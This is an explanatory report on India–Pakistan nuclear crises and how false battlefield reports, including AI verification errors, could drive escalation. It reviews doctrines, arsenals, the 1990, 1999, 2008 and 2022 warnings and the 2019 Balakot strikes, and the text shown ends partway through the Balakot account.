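# AI Errors, False Battlefield Reports and Escalation in India–Pakistan Nuclear Crises

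## Nuclear crises in South Asia and the ways false information reaches leaders

India and Pakistan share a long land border and have gone through a series of military crises since 1998, when both tested nuclear weapons. Several of these crises involved false or disputed battlefield reports about aircraft shot down, air bases destroyed and death tolls. Leaders and publics often reacted before anyone could establish what had happened. People and armed forces now ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems whether a video is genuine or a strike took place, and the systems sometimes give the wrong answer. How much harm a wrong answer could do depends on what the two states would do with their nuclear weapons, how little time they would have to decide, and how a report travels from a battlefield to a prime minister.

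The rivalry began in 1947, when British India split into India and Pakistan. Three wars (1947–48, 1965 and 1971) did not resolve their dispute over Kashmir, a mountainous region that both claim. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood (2026) credits nuclear weapons with helping to prevent a full-scale war since 1998, but also describes a pattern of smaller violence in which militants attack Indians, and India blames Pakistan and responds with force. Pakistan, which denies instigating the militant attacks, struck back in 2019 and 2025.

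### Arsenals, doctrines and flight times

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that India had about 190 nuclear warheads in January 2026, slightly more than a year earlier, and that Pakistan had about 170, roughly unchanged. Neither government discloses a number, so Kristensen and Korda (2026) based the estimates in *World nuclear forces* on observations of each country's forces and on the fissile material it has probably produced.

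| Warheads assigned to | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 48 | 36 |
| Land-based missiles | 104 | 126 |
| Submarine missiles | 12 | none |
| Other warheads in store | 26 | 8 |
| Total | 190 | 170 |

Pakistan stores its warheads separately from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Analysts long assumed that India did the same, but Kristensen and Korda now think India may occasionally send about 12 warheads to sea on one submarine, an assessment they call very uncertain. Because most weapons on both sides must be assembled or loaded before use, Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, describe the situation as "recessed deterrence", meaning that either state would have to take several steps before it could credibly threaten nuclear use. During the Cold War, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union kept missiles ready to launch.

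India has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. Under its doctrine, as summarised by the Prime Minister's Office (2003), India would use them only to retaliate for a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere, and that retaliation would be "massive". The one exception is that India keeps the option of nuclear retaliation for a major attack with biological or chemical weapons. Defence Minister Rajnath Singh cast some doubt on the pledge in 2019, when he said that future policy "depends on the circumstances". Ankit Panda thought the remark vindicated long-standing Chinese and Pakistani scepticism. In May 2026 Singh said in Hanoi that India remained committed to no first use, according to News On AIR's *Defence Minister Rajnath Singh describes Operation Sindoor as testament to India's transformation* (2026). Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who once headed Pakistan's nuclear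 programme, had already dismissed the pledge as "an academic formulation aimed at point scoring" in an e-mail quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2019).

Pakistan makes no such promise. Its policy of "full-spectrum deterrence" calls for nuclear weapons of many ranges and yields, so that it can threaten a nuclear response to a conventional invasion as well as to a nuclear strike. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) explains the policy largely as a response to "Cold Start", an alleged Indian plan for quick conventional attacks too limited to provoke nuclear retaliation. Kidwai imagined eight or nine Indian brigades, about 32,000 to 36,000 soldiers, crossing the border within two to four days. Pakistan countered with the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of about 70 kilometres.

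The two doctrines are dangerous in combination. If Pakistan fired a Nasr with a nuclear warhead at Indian troops on Pakistani soil, the strike would count as a nuclear attack on Indian forces under India's 2003 doctrine, and India's declared response is massive retaliation. Sood notes that India draws no distinction between tactical and strategic nuclear weapons.

Pakistanis disagree about how well the policy works. In *Chaghai, Marka-e-Haq and Deterrence by Design* (2026), Zahir Kazmi, an adviser at the military body that manages Pakistan's arsenal, holds that deterrence "worked fully" in the conflict of May 2025 because it prevented general war. Sadia Tasleem, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (2026), replies that the promise was to stop aggression at every level, and that it did not stop that crisis. The two largely agree on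 the facts but judge the policy against different promises. Kazmi worries that if Indian planners read Pakistani restraint as bluff, the next crisis could start from false confidence.

Pakistan keeps its conditions for nuclear use vague, but in January 2002 Kidwai described four to visiting Italian scientists. India would have to take a large part of Pakistan's territory, destroy a large part of its land or air forces, strangle its economy, or destabilise it from within. Yusuf and Zeb find the list reassuring because the conditions are extreme. But a leader in Islamabad would have to judge the first two from battlefield reports of how much ground the army had lost and how much of the air force survived. One false report of a ruined air base would fall far short of the second condition, but several in one night, with communications down, would be harder to dismiss.

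Warning times are also short. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Night of Murder*, calculates that a Shaheen missile from inside Pakistan would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes, and that India's Pralay missile would hit Islamabad in less than six. A Soviet intercontinental missile needed about thirty minutes to reach the United States. Lewis considers it extremely unlikely that a warning would reach either prime minister before the missile landed. In 2022 an Indian missile accidentally strayed into Pakistan and spent 3 minutes 46 seconds of its 6 minutes 46 seconds of flight over Pakistani territory, by the Pakistani military's figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, gave a much shorter time for an Indian cruise missile aimed at the Nur Khan air base in May 2025. NDTV reported him as saying that the military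 had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether it might carry a nuclear warhead. Sanaullah is a politician describing a radar operator's problem, and he had a reason to stress how reckless the Indian strike was.

Leaders have only a few minutes after a launch, too little time to check much. They will have formed their beliefs about the enemy's losses and plans over the preceding hours or days.

### Six crises since 1998

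Yusuf and Zeb count six militarised crises since the nuclear tests, and Sood names them. In 1999 Indian and Pakistani forces fought around Kargil, in Kashmir. In 2001–02, after an attack on India's Parliament, India mobilised nearly 800,000 troops and Pakistan mobilised in reply, but neither attacked. The 2008 crisis followed the attack on Mumbai, and the 2016 crisis followed an attack on Indian soldiers at Uri. In 2019 a suicide bombing in Kashmir led to an Indian air strike near Balakot, inside Pakistan, and to Pakistani retaliation. In 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, the two sides exchanged missile, drone and air strikes for four days. The count excludes a 1990 crisis, which came before either country had openly tested nuclear weapons, and the stray missile of 2022, but both also matter for how warnings are handled.

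India and Pakistan have shown considerable restraint in past crises. Yusuf and Zeb found no public evidence that Pakistan began preparing nuclear weapons for use in any of the five crises they studied, and they prefer the phrase "crises in a nuclearized environment" to "nuclear crises". On 1 January 2002, with their armies facing each other, the two governments still exchanged their annual lists of nuclear facilities. Sood also finds leaders on both sides more careful than their reputation suggests. Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022 and Sood was a career Indian diplomat, so both have some interest in presenting the crises as well managed. But Kristensen and Korda, who have no such interest, also conclude that both governments took deliberate steps in May 2025 to keep the fighting conventional. They add that the clash left a serious risk of rapid and unexpected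 escalation. Lewis is wary of taking comfort from past escapes, because Cold War leaders were also sure they understood their crises.

### Misperception and escalation

The American political scientist Robert Jervis studied such mistakes in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He used the term misperception broadly, to include wrong inferences about other states and misjudgements of how they would react. For the South Asian cases, it is enough to define a misperception as a false belief about an adversary's actions, losses or intentions. Lewis gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, believed that the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in Cuba ready to meet an invasion. He learned at a conference with Fidel Castro in 1992 that the warheads had already been there.

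Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope, and analysts classify it by how it comes about. In deliberate escalation, a government chooses to escalate, for example by bombing a bigger target to force its opponent to give way. Accidental escalation begins with something no leader ordered, such as a technical fault or a crew firing without permission. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a government orders an action that has unintended effects or that the enemy interprets in a way the government did not intend.

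Cold War planners worried about inadvertent escalation. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026) describes the standard scenario, in which a conventional attack convinces its target that a strike on its nuclear forces is coming, and the target feels it must use those forces or lose them. This could also happen in South Asia, because India and Pakistan both own aircraft and missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. A radar crew cannot tell which kind an approaching aircraft or missile is carrying. A commander who bombs such missiles may think he is fighting a conventional war, while the other side sees its nuclear deterrent under attack. In May 2025 India struck air and missile bases to which Kristensen and Korda attribute nuclear missions.

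False information can contribute to any of these, or to a mixture of them. For example, a leader could deliberately retaliate for an attack that never happened, and the other side, knowing it had not attacked, would see the retaliation as unprovoked aggression.

### Two kinds of verification error

Someone usually checks a report before acting on it. A verification error happens when a person or machine judges a false report, image or recording to be true, or a true one to be false.

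Suppose that on the second night of a crisis, an anonymous account posts a video of burning hangars and says Pakistani missiles have destroyed an Indian air base. The video actually shows a factory fire in another country years earlier. A television producer asks a chatbot whether the clip shows the base, the chatbot says yes, and the channel runs it as confirmed. This is a false confirmation, a verification error that passes a false report as true. By morning, Indian politicians are demanding revenge, even though the base is still working.

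Suppose that a villager films real damage at a Pakistani missile garrison, where an Indian drone has crashed off course. An Indian officer who knows that nobody ordered a strike there runs the film through a detection tool. The tool wrongly labels it a deepfake (audio, image or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen), and he sets it aside. This is a false rejection, a verification error that dismisses a true report as false or fabricated. When Pakistan moves its remaining missiles out of the garrison for safety, Indian commanders, unaware of the damage, mistake the move for preparations for an attack.

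A tool that labels more videos fake will let fewer fabrications through but will also reject more genuine footage. In a crisis full of fabrications, suspicion seems sensible, so rejected genuine footage may be harder to notice than accepted fabrications.

### The official channel and the public channel

Information reaches leaders by two routes. The official channel runs through sensors, intelligence analysts and commanders. It starts with a report, such as a radar track, a satellite image or a pilot's account of what his bomb hit. Analysts check the report against other sensors and sources if there is time. Their conclusion usually loses some of its caveats as it moves up the chain, until advisers present it as what the government knows. Leaders then decide how to act. In India, the national security adviser chairs the Executive Council, which gives advice, but only the Political Council,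 under the prime minister, can authorise nuclear use. In Pakistan, the prime minister chairs the National Command Authority, and the Strategic Plans Division, which Kazmi advises, does its planning and carries out its orders.

Mistakes can enter at any stage of reporting. A pilot may overestimate the damage, an analyst may trust one sensor too much, or a subordinate may soften bad news. Korda warned in SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that nobody can assume leaders of nuclear-armed states drifting towards authoritarianism will receive accurate data in a crisis.

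The public channel consists of news, social media and public opinion. A report in this channel may be a phone video, a spokesman's claim or a fabrication. Journalists, volunteer fact-checkers and ordinary users check these reports, some of them now by asking a chatbot, but many people pass them on without checking. Belief therefore forms among the public instead of among officials at a briefing. Leaders may come to believe a report themselves, or they may doubt it but still have to answer to a public that believes it, and suffer politically if they back down from a threat (what scholars call audience costs).

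Wan describes how mainstream broadcasters in both India and Pakistan carried AI-made content about successful strikes and captured territory during the May 2025 crisis. Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May*, published by the Stimson Center, found that both governments declared victory and that there was so much misinformation that even a careful later account could draw only tentative conclusions.

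The channels also overlap. India's Chief of Defence Staff said that his forces spent about 15 per cent of their time during the operation countering fake news, so officers were clearly watching the public channel. Governments also use it to send signals to each other. During the 2001–02 stand-off, the hotline between the two armies' directors of military operations went unused, and Yusuf and Zeb describe almost all communication as passing through public statements or third parties, above all the United States. One government could mistake a threat the other meant for domestic voters for a threat of war.

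When false information passes from one channel to another, it can mislead anyone who checks a report by looking for agreement between sources. If an intelligence officer and a news anchor have both relied on the same false video, the leader hears the claim from both and mistakes the two reports for independent confirmation. A chatbot that drew its answer from news coverage of the video would add a third report but no new evidence.

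Most of the crises on the list happened before people could consult AI chatbots, but they are still the best evidence on the later steps of both channels. Governments have long had to make decisions with bad information, and a prime minister with a wrong damage report faces much the same choice whether the mistake came from a pilot or a chatbot. These crises show which reports leaders believed, which ones they waited to confirm, and what they did in the meantime. AI mostly changes the earlier steps. It can produce the false report, as with the fabricated clips of 2025, or wrongly confirm one from another source, and people may check a machine's answer less carefully than a colleague's.

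## Doubtful warnings to leaders in 1990, 1999, 2008 and 2022

At least four times between 1990 and 2022, governments received an urgent warning about India or Pakistan based on false, weak or ambiguous evidence. In 1990 and 1999, American intelligence officers reported that Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons. In 2008, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war. In 2022, Pakistani radar crews watched an unannounced Indian missile cross the border and, with no word from India, had to work out whether it was an attack. All four warnings came through official channels, which have staff and procedures to catch errors.

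### The American alarm of 1990

In the winter of 1989–90, an armed uprising began in Indian-held Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of training and arming the rebels, Pakistan denied it, and by spring each army was suspicious of the other's movements near the border. Neither government admitted to having nuclear weapons, though foreign analysts thought both could assemble a few. In May, President George H. W. Bush sent Robert Gates, his deputy national security adviser, to Islamabad and New Delhi to urge both sides to step back.

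*On the Nuclear Edge*, an article by the journalist Seymour Hersh in The New Yorker in March 1993, gave an alarming account of why Gates had gone. It reported that American intelligence had detected an order from Pakistan's army chief to assemble at least one nuclear weapon. It also reported that satellites had picked up signs of an evacuation at Kahuta, where Pakistan enriched uranium, and a guarded truck convoy heading from a suspected weapons store to an air base. F-16s were said to be waiting there with their pilots aboard. Richard Kerr, then deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), told Hersh that he had found the episode more frightening than the Cuban missile crisis. Gates, for his part, said he was convinced that a war, once it began, would become nuclear, a view that did not depend on any bomb having left its store.

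People who had worked on the crisis disputed Hersh's story almost at once. In 1994 the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, brought together American, Indian and Pakistani officials who had handled the crisis. Robert Oakley and William Clark, the American ambassadors in Islamabad and New Delhi in 1990, knew of no good evidence that Pakistan had readied nuclear weapons. The political scientist Devin Hagerty largely agreed in *Nuclear Deterrence in South Asia* (1995–96). He thought both governments had been careful because each knew the other could probably build a bomb, and that neither needed to move one to show this.

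During the crisis, military attachés from the two American embassies travelled to the border areas and saw no preparations for a large offensive. Gates also offered each government American intelligence on whether the other was pulling its forces back, so that neither would have to rely on its rival's word.

Outsiders still cannot determine what the agencies saw, because the intercepts and photographs behind Hersh's account have never become public. Kerr may have read material that the ambassadors did not, and the ambassadors had their own reporting to defend. Pakistan's ability to build a weapon is better established. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify to Congress that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and most American aid stopped as the law required. But a country that can build a bomb is not necessarily ready to drop one, and Hersh's sources may have confused the two.

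The alarm did little harm, partly because it reached Washington. Officials there who believed that Pakistan was arming its aircraft responded by sending an envoy, whereas an Indian prime minister with the same report would have had to consider attacking the air base.

### The missile warning at Blair House, 1999

In 1999 American intelligence again reported Pakistani nuclear preparations, and this time a president raised the report with a Pakistani leader in person. That spring Pakistani soldiers had crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied heights near Kargil that overlook the road to Indian positions in Ladakh. Pakistan's government said the men were Kashmiri militants. By July its forces were losing ground, and Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif flew to Washington to ask President Bill Clinton for help.

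Bruce Riedel, who handled South Asia on Clinton's National Security Council (NSC) staff, took notes at the meeting and described it in *American Diplomacy and the 1999 Kargil Summit at Blair House* (2002). He wrote that the administration had just received disturbing evidence that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear arsenal for possible use. At the meeting on 4 July, Clinton asked Sharif whether he knew that his military was getting nuclear-tipped missiles ready. Sharif seemed taken aback and answered only that India was probably doing the same. When Clinton asked whether he had ordered the preparations, Sharif denied it and said he feared for his life at home. By the end of the day he had agreed to pull Pakistani forces back behind the Line.

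Riedel did not say what the evidence was. Sood thinks American satellites may have seen activity at the Tilla Jogian missile range and at Sargodha air base, where Pakistan kept missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft. The political scientist Vipin Narang, whose 2014 book Sood cites, found the record of any preparations ambiguous. Both India and Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's army chief in 1999, denied having moved nuclear weapons. Musharraf also wrote in his memoir, *In the Line of Fire* (2006), that Pakistan's nuclear capability was not yet operational in 1999 and that talk of preparing a strike was preposterous.

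Both men had a stake in their versions. Riedel's account makes Clinton's diplomacy look more urgent, and Musharraf had planned the operation that his critics called reckless. Musharraf's claim also fits poorly with hints from Pakistani officials at the time. On 30 May 1999 Foreign Secretary Shamshad Ahmad said that Pakistan would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal", and two days later a spokesman had to explain that Ahmad had not meant nuclear weapons.

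American analysts may also have seen real movement and misread its purpose. A commander who fears an air raid on a missile base will send the missiles to hidden sites, and from a satellite this looks much like preparing to fire them. Sood treats the reported preparations as a gesture aimed at India that backfired because India did not respond.

Clinton's question to Sharif was a kind of check on the report, but Sharif may not have known the answer. Sood writes that Indian officials already suspected Sharif was not fully informed, and that it later emerged that the generals had not properly briefed Pakistan's political leaders about Kargil. Sharif's surprise could therefore mean either that the report was false or that his own army had withheld the information from him.

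India obtained much firmer evidence during the same war. On the night of 26 May its intelligence service intercepted a telephone call between Musharraf, who was visiting Beijing, and General Mohammad Aziz Khan, his chief of general staff, in Islamabad. The conversation showed that the army had planned and carried out the incursion. Indian intelligence intercepted another call between them a few days later, and Indian troops found the body of at least one Pakistani soldier. In June India sent the transcripts to Sharif through a back channel and showed them to other governments. Officials abroad could compare the conversations with the fighting and Pakistan's public statements. Clinton offered no evidence for his missile report that Sharif or anyone else outside the American government could examine.

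### The hoax call of November 2008

The best-documented false warning in the rivalry began with a telephone call. On 26 November 2008 ten members of Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, attacked hotels, a railway station and a Jewish centre in Mumbai, killing more than 170 people over three days. Pakistani leaders expected India to hit back. Yusuf and Zeb quote Mahmud Durrani, then Pakistan's national security adviser, who recalled putting the chance of Indian military action at 50 to 60 per cent.

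Late on Friday 28 November, while gunmen were still holding out in the Taj Mahal Hotel, a man telephoned President Asif Ali Zardari's office and said he was Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister. Zardari's staff were supposed to write down the number and message, consult the foreign ministry and the diplomatic mission, and then ring back. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which broke the story a week later, senior staff skipped these steps because of the tension over Mumbai and put the man through. He ignored Zardari's conciliatory tone and threatened military action unless Pakistan moved at once against those behind the attack.

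Many people in the presidency concluded that war was coming. Aides advised Prime Minister Yousuf Raza Gilani to return from Lahore to the capital. The government sent the air force chief's plane to New Delhi to fetch Foreign Minister Shah Mehmood Qureshi, who was there on an official visit and already had a seat on a commercial flight that evening. On Saturday morning, fighter jets carrying live ammunition patrolled over Islamabad and Rawalpindi. That afternoon, security officials told journalists that the next 24 to 48 hours would be critical and that Pakistan might move tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. One senior official told Dawn that war might not have been imminent but that Pakistan could not take chances.

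#### How the hoax came apart

The impostor also rang the US State Department, but its operations centre would not connect him to Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state. *The Unfinished Crisis*, a Stimson Center study based on interviews with American officials (Nayak and Krepon, 2012), adds that the same person tried and failed to reach President George W. Bush through the White House switchboard. By a later Pakistani account, he had first rung Mukherjee's office that night, claiming to be Pakistan's president. The Indian operator promised a call back while officials checked, whereas Zardari's staff put him through without checking.

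Washington heard of the threat indirectly, when a foreign diplomat told an NSC official who was away for Thanksgiving. The official first wondered whether there had been a call, then worried about how an inexperienced government with nuclear weapons would react. American officials had little independent information to check the rumour against. One participant told Nayak and Krepon that for the first two days the government's task forces were watching CNN and relaying what they saw.

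Rice doubted the report because Indian officials had been telling her for two days that they wanted to calm things down. She asked her staff to get Mukherjee on the telephone, but they could not find him, and for a few hours this made the hoax seem more believable. By her own account, she grew nervous and began to wonder whether he was avoiding her because India was preparing for war. Meanwhile, Pakistani officials were appealing to China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. When Mukherjee finally called back, he was at home in West Bengal, and he asked whether he would be there if his government were about to start a war.

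Once they had Mukherjee's denial, American diplomats worked to calm the Pakistanis, and by late Saturday evening the alarm in Islamabad was subsiding. The scare had lasted about a day. Bush sent Rice to the region, and she reached New Delhi on 3 December.

#### Two wrong confirmations

Pakistani officials checked the call afterward and were misled, because their records showed a number at the Indian foreign ministry. *India dismisses hoax call claim* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2008) quotes Information Minister Sherry Rehman as saying that the call had come from a verified official number there. Indian officials told the Americans that nobody had made such a call from the ministry, and hinted that someone had manipulated the caller ID.

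Pakistani investigators later offered a simpler explanation, that the Indian ministry had called to check on the man who had claimed to be Zardari. If they were right, the number was genuine but was not evidence of a threat. Officials in Islamabad would then have falsely confirmed the threat by matching a real record to the wrong conversation, without any equipment failing.

An Indian diplomat then made a similar mistake. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* draws on American embassy cables that WikiLeaks obtained. On 1 December Gaitri Kumar, the Indian foreign ministry official responsible for the Americas, told American diplomats that Mukherjee had indeed telephoned Zardari. India's national security adviser contradicted her later that day, but until then an American official could have cited India's foreign ministry as proof that the threat was real. Kumar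 corrected herself on 3 December. David Mulford, the American ambassador, suspected that she had misinterpreted talking points that Mukherjee's office had prepared in case Zardari rang.

Mulford still concluded that Mukherjee had not made the call. Mukherjee and the national security adviser had both denied it, and Mulford knew that an impostor had also approached the State Department. The error did little damage because the alert in Pakistan was over by then, but it could have done a great deal on the Friday night.

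#### A president who still believed it

Zardari does not seem to have accepted at the time that he had been tricked. In Dawn's *WikiLeaks and me* (2011), the Indian broadcaster Karan Thapar recalls interviewing him by satellite on 29 November. After the interview, Zardari asked Thapar to advise Mukherjee, India's foreign minister, not to ring people up and threaten them. When Thapar passed this on, Mukherjee replied that it would not be proper for a foreign minister to telephone a head of state directly. The presidency could have noticed this breach of protocol too.

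On 30 November India's high commissioner in Islamabad, Satyabrata Pal, asked Thapar to assure Zardari that the caller had been an impostor. Zardari, who no longer expected an attack, chuckled and said that the call was not a hoax because his officials had the number. He then called the matter "a closed chapter" and said that the Indians should forget about it.

Pakistan's government had mistaken a prank for an Indian threat, and once the story was public, some Indians treated its alarm as a deliberate fraud. In *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008), issued on 7 December, Mukherjee wrote that his only conversation with a Pakistani leader since the attack had been with Qureshi. He found it worrying that a neighbouring state would consider acting on a hoax, and he blamed people in Pakistan who wanted to draw attention away from Mumbai. Dawn quoted an unsourced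 report in an Indian newspaper that officials in New Delhi attributed the hoax to Pakistan's military intelligence agency, the Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI). A diplomat with knowledge of the calls did confirm the outline of the story to Reuters, in a dispatch that the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL carried.

#### Who made the call

Some senior diplomats and intelligence officials were at first convinced that the caller worked in the Indian foreign ministry. A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* reported that investigators had named Omar Saeed Sheikh, a Pakistani militant in prison for the 2002 kidnapping and murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. They said he had used a smuggled mobile phone with a British SIM card in Hyderabad jail, in southern Pakistan, after his wife had kept him informed of events in Mumbai. They also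 said he had called General Ashfaq Parvez Kayani, the army chief, as well as Zardari, to raise tension between India and Pakistan.

Some of this account has support. Allauddin Abbasi, a senior prisons official, confirmed to Dawn that Sheikh had telephones and SIM cards in Hyderabad jail, and said that he had arranged Sheikh's transfer to Karachi. The army's spokesman, Major General Athar Abbas, did not believe that Kayani had taken such a call. The Federal Investigation Agency never questioned Sheikh about the Mumbai attacks. Yusuf and Zeb (2026) accept that a jailed militant was responsible.

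The investigators' timeline is harder to accept. They said they reached their findings within hours and that intelligence officers raided the jail on the morning of 29 November. Yet President Zardari was still blaming the Indian ministry on 30 November, and Information Minister Rehman was doing so publicly a week later. Either the findings did not reach them, or the investigators later understated how long the work took.

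Rice's memoir raises the possibility that a real conversation caused at least part of the panic. According to NDTV's *Post 26/11, Condoleezza panicked when she couldn't reach Pranab*, she writes that Mukherjee told her Qureshi had taken some stern words in their real conversation the wrong way. Mukherjee said he had spoken of Pakistan leaving India no choice but war. But his public statement mentions no threat, and Qureshi told a press conference in Islamabad that the conversation had been cordial. Most likely, there were two calls that day, one real and one fake, and Rice's recollection merges the confusion over both. It is also possible that Mukherjee was sharper with Qureshi than either man later acknowledged.

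#### How close it came

Dawn wrote that some world leaders thought the chance of an accidental war was very high. One former NSC official told Nayak and Krepon that the call "changed everything" and could have let events spin out of control. Yet most of the American officials they interviewed considered the Mumbai crisis less dangerous than those of 1999 and 2001–02. Yusuf and Zeb found no nuclear threats from either side. India alerted its air force and asked two army brigades on exercise near the border to stay there, but it did not mobilise. Foreign Secretary Shivshankar Menon told Mulford on 29 November that India was "sitting mum".

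The armed patrols were a limited response that Pakistan could call off in a day. Its plan for an actual attack was more dangerous. According to Yusuf and Zeb, the military had picked out installations in India to hit with conventional weapons immediately after any Indian strike. That plan would have left little time to check a false report that bombs had already fallen, whereas a threat of bombing left Pakistan's leaders time to telephone friendly governments.

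The Americans who helped expose the hoax later added to the confusion. Senator John McCain visited the region in December and gave Pakistani leaders the impression that India intended to strike and that Washington could not stop it. It was unclear whether the White House had approved the message. Pakistan sent word through Admiral Mike Mullen, the most senior American military officer, that it would retaliate immediately.

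The presidency's procedures were simple and would probably have worked. Dawn reported that officials tightened them afterwards. Calling back on a known number would have exposed the impostor in 2008 and would expose a cloned voice just as easily, but officials would have to be willing to keep a foreign minister waiting during a crisis.

### The stray missile of March 2022

At 6.43 pm on 9 March 2022, by Pakistan's account, its air force radar picked up a fast object near Sirsa, in northern India. The object flew towards India's Mahajan firing range, then turned towards Pakistan and crossed the border at about 40,000 feet and around three times the speed of sound. It came down near Mian Channu, a town in Punjab province, about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It was a missile with no explosive warhead, and it damaged some property but killed nobody.

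India did not warn Pakistan during the missile's flight or explain itself that night. The military hotline was working, but Bloomberg, citing unnamed officials, reported the following week that India had not used it and that Indian officers were busy shutting down other missile systems to prevent another launch. Pakistan's military spokesman, Major General Babar Iftikhar, made the incident public on the evening of 10 March and asked India to explain it. On 11 March, India's defence ministry said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused an accidental firing, which it called deeply regrettable.

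Pakistan's radar showed where the missile had started, how fast it flew and where it was heading, but not whether anyone had meant to fire it or what it carried. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to launch a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested that something was amiss.

Several facts available that evening pointed towards an accident. The missile was alone, it had changed course in flight, and it struck nothing of military value. There was also no crisis under way, and the ceasefire along the Line of Control, which the two armies had renewed in February 2021, was holding. Prime Minister Imran Khan said a few days later that Pakistan could have responded but had chosen restraint. He had political reasons to describe the decision this way, but Pakistan did not retaliate in the minutes after the missile landed or in the two days before India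 explained what had happened.

Moeed Yusuf, then Pakistan's national security adviser, complained publicly that India had needed more than two days to admit the missile was its own, and questioned India's ability to handle such weapons. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation. India refused and held its own inquiry, and in August 2022 the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers for not following standard procedures. It also identified the missile as a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia.

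By then the explanation had changed from a technical fault to human error. When one of the officers later went to court to contest his dismissal, the air force blamed the crew for failing to disconnect the missiles' combat connectors before moving them. The officer replied that he had been trained only in maintenance. Pakistan has never had independent access to the evidence, so it has had to rely on India's account of why the missile launched and why nobody destroyed it in flight.

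### What kept the episodes from growing

Time helped most in 1990, when the crisis lasted for weeks, long enough for attachés to drive to the border and look. In 2008 it took about a day to expose the hoax, which was available only because the caller had threatened a future attack. The siege in Mumbai also gave Washington time. One NSC official told Nayak and Krepon that its length had helped, because the Indian government could not turn to retaliation while gunmen still held the hotel.

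A second source resolved doubts about a warning when it was independent of the first. Rice's conversation with Mukherjee was a good check because he was the one person certain to know whether he had made the call. The recorded number and Kumar's statement looked like additional sources, but both were wrong. Clinton could not find a good second source in 1999, but he did not need one to win a withdrawal from Sharif. Sharif had reason to retreat whether or not anyone was preparing missiles, because Pakistan was already losing on the mountainside and had little support abroad.

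The United States acted as the third party in 1990, 1999 and 2008, and was also the source of the alarm in two of those crises. Its officials risked less by being wrong because nobody was threatening Washington. In 2022 the missile landed before any foreign government could have intervened. Pakistani commanders had to decide whether to wait, relying only on their own radar picture and a general sense that India had no reason to attack.

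That last judgement would have been much harder if a missile had landed in Punjab on the night of 28 November 2008, when Pakistan's president believed that India had just threatened him with war and the country's air force was about to start flying armed patrols. A somewhat similar incident happened two weeks later. On 12 and 13 December, Indian jets entered Pakistani airspace over Kashmir and near Lahore, flying two to four kilometres in by Pakistan's account. According to Yusuf and Zeb, Pakistan publicly accepted India's explanation that the pilots had strayed, and within the week it put its army, navy and air force on red alert.

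## The 2019 Balakot air strikes and the competing claims of success

In February 2019 India bombed a site inside Pakistan, Pakistan retaliated the next day, and both governments publicly claimed victory. They disagreed about how many people India had killed, how many aircraft each side had lost and how many pilots Pakistan had captured. Analysts have since checked most of these claims against satellite images, wreckage and later official statements. The most alarming claim, that for a few hours each government believed the other was preparing nuclear weapons, became public only in 2023 and has the least evidence behind it.

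### From the bombing to the pilot's return

On 14 February a suicide bomber drove a car full of explosives into a convoy carrying Indian paramilitary police through Pulwama, in Indian-held Kashmir. Ajay Bisaria, who headed the Indian high commission in Islamabad, recalls in *Pulwama* that when the first reports arrived there, he assumed only a handful of people had died or been hurt. Most sources put the dead at 40, though Yusuf and Zeb give 44. Jaish-e-Mohammed (JeM), a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed responsibility.

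Pakistani officials hinted that India had staged the bombing. Yusuf and Zeb point out that the convoy travelled without security cover despite at least eleven intelligence alerts about such attacks. But ignored alerts are better evidence of negligence than of a plot, and JeM had claimed responsibility. Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who faced a general election in April and May, promised revenge. John Bolton, the American national security adviser, told his Indian counterpart that he supported India's right to defend itself. Pakistan's foreign minister could not reach the American secretary of state in the days before India struck.

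At about 3 am on 26 February, Indian Mirage 2000 jets bombed a wooded ridge near Balakot, where JeM ran a religious school. Balakot lies outside Kashmir, and Indian aircraft had not attacked undisputed Pakistani territory since the 1971 war. India's foreign secretary, Vijay Gokhale, called the raid "non-military pre-emptive action" against a training camp, according to the Singapore research institute ISAS (2019). Pakistan's military spokesman, Major General Asif Ghafoor, tweeted about the incursion before India announced it. Pakistan first said that its air force had forced the Indian planes back.

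Pakistani leaders did not yet know what the bombs had hit and decided to wait for daylight to find out. Yusuf and Zeb consider the wait fortunate, because Pakistan believed the type of aircraft India had sent could carry nuclear weapons. A more nervous government might have taken the raid for the start of an attack on its arsenal.

Pakistan struck back in daylight on 27 February, dropping bombs in Indian-held Kashmir. According to Yusuf and Zeb, its pilots locked on to military targets, including an ammunition depot, and then deliberately released their weapons about 500 yards away to show what they could have destroyed. India said that Pakistan had tried to hit military installations and that Indian fighters had foiled the attack. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured its pilot, Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman.

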